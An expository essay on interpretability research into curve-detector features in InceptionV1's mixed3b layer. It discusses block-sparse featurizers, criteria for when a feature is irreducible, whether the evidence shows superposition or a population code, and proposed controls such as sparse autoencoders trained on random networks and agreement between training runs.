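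Results from DINOv3, a newer vision transformer, make this a realistic concern. Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by the number of bits needed to describe one of the model's activation vectors to a given accuracy. Larger blocks save bits because there are fewer active units to identify. For example, identifying 32 active directions out of 4,096 takes about 266 bits, while identifying 8 active blocks out of 1,024, each with four directions, takes about 65. But every extra dimension adds a coordinate to describe. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

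On DINOv3, the Grassmannian BSF's blocks of size 16 had an average effective rank of about ten. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a block uses, including weak ones. A measure that gives more weight to the strongest dimensions averaged about three.

Fel and colleagues don't report the curve experiment with smaller blocks. If each harmonic's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions, the best three dimensions would hold about 68% of the variance in the 16-dimensional block. With blocks that small, the BSF might use a second or third block for curves. Whether curves are "one feature" could therefore depend on block size, much as the number of SAE curve features depends on dictionary size.

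### Is the block a single feature?

A group of dimensions isn't necessarily one feature, since one could put any two features side by side and call the result two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a criterion for telling the difference. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in one of two ways:

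- It separates into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might.
- It is a mixture of cases that don't occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Their example is a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. Because real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, Engels and colleagues also defined two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, so a low value suggests independent parts. The mixture index is

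M = max P(|v · f + c| < ε · √E[(v · f + c)²]),

where f is the feature's vector, and the maximum runs over all directions v and constants c. It measures how often the feature falls into a narrow band, and a high value suggests a mixture. In their test on days of the week, ε was 0.1.

Fel and colleagues don't report either score for the curve block, and the block might not pass. For points spread evenly around a circle in a plane, the best band lies near the edge and contains about 22% of them. But in the cosine model, each curve neuron doesn't fire for 270 of the 360 degrees, so a band around zero on that neuron's axis contains at least 75% of orientations. A block that preserves those responses would look much more like a mixture than a plain circle does. The comparison with dog breeds isn't exact, because neighbouring curve neurons fire together.

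The answer also depends on how the strengths of real curves are distributed. Suppose a curve of strength s and orientation θ adds s(cos θ, sin θ) to the activity, with all orientations equally common. If the strengths followed a Rayleigh distribution, the points would form a round Gaussian cloud with independent coordinates, so by this criterion the plane would contain two separate features rather than one circular feature. A fair test would therefore need activity from photographs, which contain curves of many strengths, as well as from drawings of uniform strength. Engels and colleagues designed their procedures for two-dimensional distributions, so the test would also need to adapt them to this block's 16 dimensions.

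### Interventions and replies

Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles they found. Their experiments on the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the view that these models use circular representations of days and months for calendar arithmetic. Fel and colleagues report no comparable experiment on InceptionV1, but they did intervene on SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They set the position within a block during generation, and moving through one block, for example, produced pretzels of different shapes. This shows that blocks can be useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't show how InceptionV1 uses curves.

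A researcher could test whether later neurons rely on the second and third harmonics by removing both from the block's contribution, leaving the first in place, and measuring how those neurons respond to drawn curves. If the neurons rely on the higher harmonics, their responses should become broader. In the earlier example, removing both harmonics would move the half-peak point from about 35 degrees back to 60. If the responses didn't change, the neurons would probably be using some other part of the activity.

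The paper by Fel and colleagues has drawn little public response so far. In a forum thread about it, one commenter welcomed the move from directions to subspaces, but objected that the method still infers concepts from how well a dictionary fits the activity, which loses information. The commenter would prefer a method that derives the manifold from the network's weights. This seems feasible for curve neurons, because researchers have already traced much of the circuit that builds them.

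No one seems to have published an independent replication of the curve result, and the outside work so far concerns language models. asher577 (2026), in *bsf_070926*, trained a BSF on Qwen3-8B with 4,096 blocks of 64 dimensions. Only 362 blocks were in use, and about eight that were always active supplied roughly half the energy. In a follow-up, *bsf_071226* (2026), a rule favouring rarely used blocks kept 1,927 of 2,048 in use. These are different models with much larger blocks, but the first run shows that a block can be active on every input without representing one recognisable property. It would help to know which photographs activate the curve block and how often it responds to photographs without curves. Fel and colleagues have released their training code, so other researchers could check this in mixed3b and repeat the test with smaller blocks.

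## What the curve evidence shows about superposition in early vision

The recovered curve orientations are direct evidence that the features in mixed3b need not line up with its neurons, but much weaker evidence that the layer has more features than dimensions. Discussions of superposition often merge these two claims.

### Features that don't line up with neurons

Gorton's SAE recovered curve features that respond selectively to orientations no single neuron detects. Each of these features must correspond to a combination of neurons, so it is not aligned with any one of them. Elhage and colleagues had used curve detectors as their example of neurons that match features one-to-one, but these results show that even this family, the best understood in the network, is only partly aligned.

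The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two by whether rotating activation space can put every feature on its own axis. A rotation can do this if the layer has no more features than dimensions and their directions are at right angles, but not if there are more features than dimensions. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls a rotated code a trivial kind of distributed representation, because rotation doesn't change the geometry.

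There is also a case in between, where the directions overlap even though there are enough dimensions for all of them.

| Feature directions | What recovers the features | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles, but off the neuron axes | A rotation | None |
| Overlapping, but no more features than dimensions | Another linear change of basis | More noise |
| More features than dimensions | A nonlinear decoder, if few features are active | Interference |

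The earlier example with neurons S and D belongs in the middle row because it has two features in two dimensions. Reading the 60-degree curve as D − S is a change of basis, not superposition in the strict sense. This adds little noise. If both neurons have independent noise of the same size, the reading has about 1.4 times as much as either neuron. However, Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlapping directions, so their definition, taken literally, would include this example. Two papers can therefore agree about a layer's activity but disagree about whether the layer is in superposition.

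A property can be readable from a layer without being one of the layer's features. Olah describes a network with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A linear probe could detect red by adding up the neurons for red shapes, but he doesn't think such a network has a feature for red. A detector for a missing orientation that adds up two neighbouring curve neurons might be a similar case. The SAE result doesn't rule this out, because the sparsity penalty favours features between neighbouring neurons anyway.

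Both claims also assume that directions are the right units. The post on polysemanticity cites an experiment by the AI company Conjecture in which scaling the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 changed their meaning for later layers. If that happens in mixed3b, a vector's direction doesn't fully determine what it represents. The post still says that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity, and acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

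### Why the size of a dictionary isn't a count

Gorton's dictionary has 768 features for the 96 neurons of the 5×5 branch, or eight per neuron. Gorton chose that ratio, so it isn't evidence that the branch holds up to eight times as many features as it has dimensions. Michaud and colleagues chose 16 features per neuron for an SAE trained on the whole of mixed3b.

Orientation makes the problem worse because an SAE can divide it among many features, each covering a narrow range of angles. One SAE that Michaud and colleagues trained on an artificial circle had twelve features per dimension, although the data contained only one property.

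The number of features in a dictionary isn't a reliable lower or upper limit on the number in the model. In Anthropic's updates of July 2024, Olah described a dictionary of 13 million features for the language model Claude. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about individual street intersections there. He estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. InceptionV1 might likewise have features too rare for Gorton's SAE to learn.

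Olah's description of a feature manifold as an infinite collection of one-dimensional features creates a further difficulty. If every orientation counts as a feature, any layer that contains a circle has infinitely many features in a few dimensions, and superposition becomes true by definition. Counting dimensions avoids this. If family i of features spans bᵢ dimensions and the layer has d, the families are in superposition when

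Σ bᵢ > d.

The three main harmonics of the curve block found by Fel and colleagues span at most six dimensions, so 16 families of that size could fit in the 5×5 branch at right angles to one another. Checking whether the branch's actual families fit this way would require a list of them with their dimensions, which neither Gorton nor Fel and colleagues give.

### Superposition between families

A defender of superposition could accept all this and still argue that superposition occurs between families. Each family might be one low-dimensional manifold, and the layer might represent more manifolds than it can keep orthogonal.

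Fel and colleagues' tests on artificial data show that this arrangement can work. From their description, the shapes together span about 237 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, yet the block-sparse featurizers recovered them well with four present at a time. Fel and colleagues note that the subspaces of families present together must not overlap in a way that makes their sum ambiguous, so their dimensions can't total more than the space's d. With six dimensions per family, up to 16 families could meet this condition at one position in the 5×5 branch.

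This shows what is possible but doesn't establish what InceptionV1 does. Fel and colleagues call the sum of manifolds a hypothesised model, and they could check the recovered manifolds against known ones only in artificial data.

The evidence for superposition from InceptionV1 itself is suggestive. Outside early vision, the clearest case is the car signal spread over dog detectors. In early vision, the neuron conv2d1/n/44 contributes to several kinds of feature, and curve features in mixed3b have some of their weight outside the 5×5 branch. These findings show that feature families share neurons, but they would also hold without superposition if all the families fitted into the available dimensions and were merely rotated relative to the neurons.

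Interference would be better evidence of superposition. Suppose the curve manifold is a flat circle, and the direction for fur has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction in which the activity moves when a curve rotates. Adding fur at the same strength as the curve would then shift the apparent orientation by about 11 degrees. A researcher could draw curves on different textures and measure these shifts. Cammarata and colleagues found that colour and fill made little difference to the curve neurons, which is evidence against strong interference from either, but they didn't measure shifts in orientation across the whole family of curve neurons.

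Olah's 2023 note also gives a reason to expect features to share neurons more within some families than between others. Four neurons that can each be on or off have 16 possible states, so they can represent 16 objects if only one appears at a time, but only four features if the features can occur in any combination. Two curves with different orientations rarely occupy the same position in a photograph, while a curve and a colour contrast often do. The network therefore loses less when two orientations share a neuron, as in the double curve neurons, than when curves share one with colours.

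### SAEs trained on random networks

Three controls would help show what the recovered orientations mean, and neither Gorton nor Fel and colleagues report any of them for InceptionV1's curve features. One is to train the same SAE on a copy of InceptionV1 with random weights. Any curve features it found would come from the photographs and the architecture rather than from what the network had learned.

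This is a serious possibility in vision, because a sparse dictionary can find orientations without any network. As Fel and colleagues recount, Olshausen and Field applied a sparse coding algorithm directly to natural images in 1996 and obtained small oriented patterns like those preferred by cells in the primary visual cortex.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the result, and asked a language model to explain 100 features from each SAE. They then measured how well the explanations predicted which words activated the features. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. When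 the network instead received fresh noise for every word, the scores fell close to chance.

The similarity between trained and random networks has limits. The random versions of small models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Features in later layers of the trained networks also responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random networks remained specific to one or a few.

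For curves, the echo could serve as a similar measure of complexity. A random network would probably still respond differently to edges at different angles, but there is no reason to expect it to contain the specific inhibition that distinguishes an arch from a bowl. If only the trained network gave features with a single petal over a wide range of radii, that would be good evidence that training produced them. The SAEs for both networks would need the same settings, because an SAE's encoder can also subtract an echo.

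Some published checks on vision models randomise the SAE but not the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which includes the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, uses SAEs with random decoder directions. In three settings, these SAEs left between 11% and 19% of the variance unexplained, but had 389 to 1,177 features active at a time. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence for a dictionary unless few features are active.

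### Agreement between training runs

Another control is to train the SAE several times from different random starting points. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that only 30% of the features of an SAE for Llama 3 8B were shared between runs. Smaller dictionaries and SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent between runs, which is encouraging for Gorton's SAEs.

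Features also matched poorly between runs on a vision model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three such runs, each with 6,144 features. In one control condition, 28.5% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another run.

Features that differ between SAE runs aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the probability that another run would contain a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, but most features fell into two groups, a larger one that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller one that reappeared in almost none. The unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. Together, however, they occupied a subspace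 that other runs reproduced, so different runs seem to have learned different directions within the same subspace.

A continuous circle of orientations should produce this kind of disagreement, but the usual matching rule might not detect it. In the cosine model with ten evenly spaced neurons, the activity vectors for two curves have a similarity of 0.7 when the curves are about 25 degrees apart. If two runs each spaced eight or more features evenly around the circle, every feature would have a match in the other run, whatever its angle.

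For curve features, comparing preferred orientations on drawn curves would be better. If the angles varied from run to run but the subspace stayed the same, counting the whole circle as one family would make more sense. This result still wouldn't show whether the family is in superposition with others.

### Whether mixed4a reads the missing orientations

The remaining control is to examine the next layer's weights. Circle detectors in mixed4a suit this test because a circle contains each orientation at a different point on its rim. Where the rim faces a missing orientation, a detector that uses that orientation separately should weight the gap feature more heavily than the features on either side.

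Let w be the detector's weights from the neurons of mixed3b at that position, and d the direction of the gap feature. The detector's weight for the feature is

w · d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + Σ wₙdₙ,

where 1 and 2 are the curve neurons on either side of the gap and the sum runs over all the other neurons, including the double curve neurons. If the sum is close to zero, the detector's response to a curve in the gap comes almost entirely from the neighbours.

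The neighbours can do this well only if the gap is narrow. If the detector gives each of them a weight of 1, then in the cosine model a curve in the middle of a 60-degree gap produces as much input to the detector as a curve at either neighbour's preferred orientation. In an 80-degree gap, it produces only about a third as much, so a circle detector that responded equally well to all parts of the rim would need input from other neurons.

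The max-pooling step between mixed3b and mixed4a complicates the test because it takes the maximum of each neuron separately. The values of S and D that reach mixed4a may come from slightly different positions, and their difference may not correspond to any single curve. A researcher would therefore have to check the weights against the detector's responses to drawn curves and circles.

The OpenAI group showed that ordinary curve neurons feed into circle detectors, which makes this test practical. A positive result would show that the network uses the recovered orientation. If double curve neurons supplied much of the sum, it would also show that the network uses shared neurons to represent that orientation. Neither finding would show that the layer has more features than dimensions.

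### Orientation as a population code

Another account from neuroscience is that the curve neurons form a population code, in which many broadly tuned cells jointly represent a continuous variable. No cell represents one exact value, and later cells decode the value from the pattern of activity. Fel and colleagues place their block-sparse featurizers in this tradition.

A simple way to read a population code is to draw an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, make its length proportional to the neuron's activation aᵢ, and take the direction of the sum:

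Σ aᵢ (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ).

With ten evenly spaced neurons and the cosine model, this estimate is always within 5 degrees of the true orientation. There is no separate feature for 18 degrees, and the neurons can represent that orientation without one.

| | Population code | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | More than the variable has dimensions | Fewer than the features |
| Sparsity | Works even if the variable is always present | Requires most features to be absent |
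| Typical failure | Two similar orientations at one position merge | Features that share neurons disturb one another |
| Silencing one neuron | Orientations near its preferred one become less precise | Several unrelated features become less precise |

The number of curve neurons in mixed3b fits a population code better than superposition. Three neurons would be enough to represent a drawn curve's orientation and strength, but the layer has ten, plus the double curve neurons. If the layer were short of dimensions, we might expect it to use fewer, although the extra neurons let later layers distinguish orientations more sharply.

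The wide gaps are harder for this account to explain. Suppose that two neighbouring neurons are 80 degrees apart and the rest of the family has the usual 36-degree spacing. For curves between 5 and 31 degrees from the middle of the gap, only one curve neuron fires. A clear curve 10 degrees from the middle produces exactly the same activity as a curve of about half the strength 30 degrees from the middle on the same side, and no later computation on the curve neurons could tell them apart. If a recovered feature keeps the same preferred orientation in such a gap when the drawn curve becomes fainter, other neurons must be contributing. Real tuning curves don't cut off this sharply, so one would first have to measure how far each neuron's response extends into the gap.

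The two accounts can also both be right. Neuroscientists have long described cells with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of different properties, so a population code can include polysemantic neurons. Orientation could be a population code within the curve family while several families share the layer's dimensions. If so, silencing the double curve neuron n/359 should make the encoding of orientation less precise in two separate ranges. Measuring whether it also disturbs anything unrelated to curves would help show how much the curve family shares dimensions with other families.
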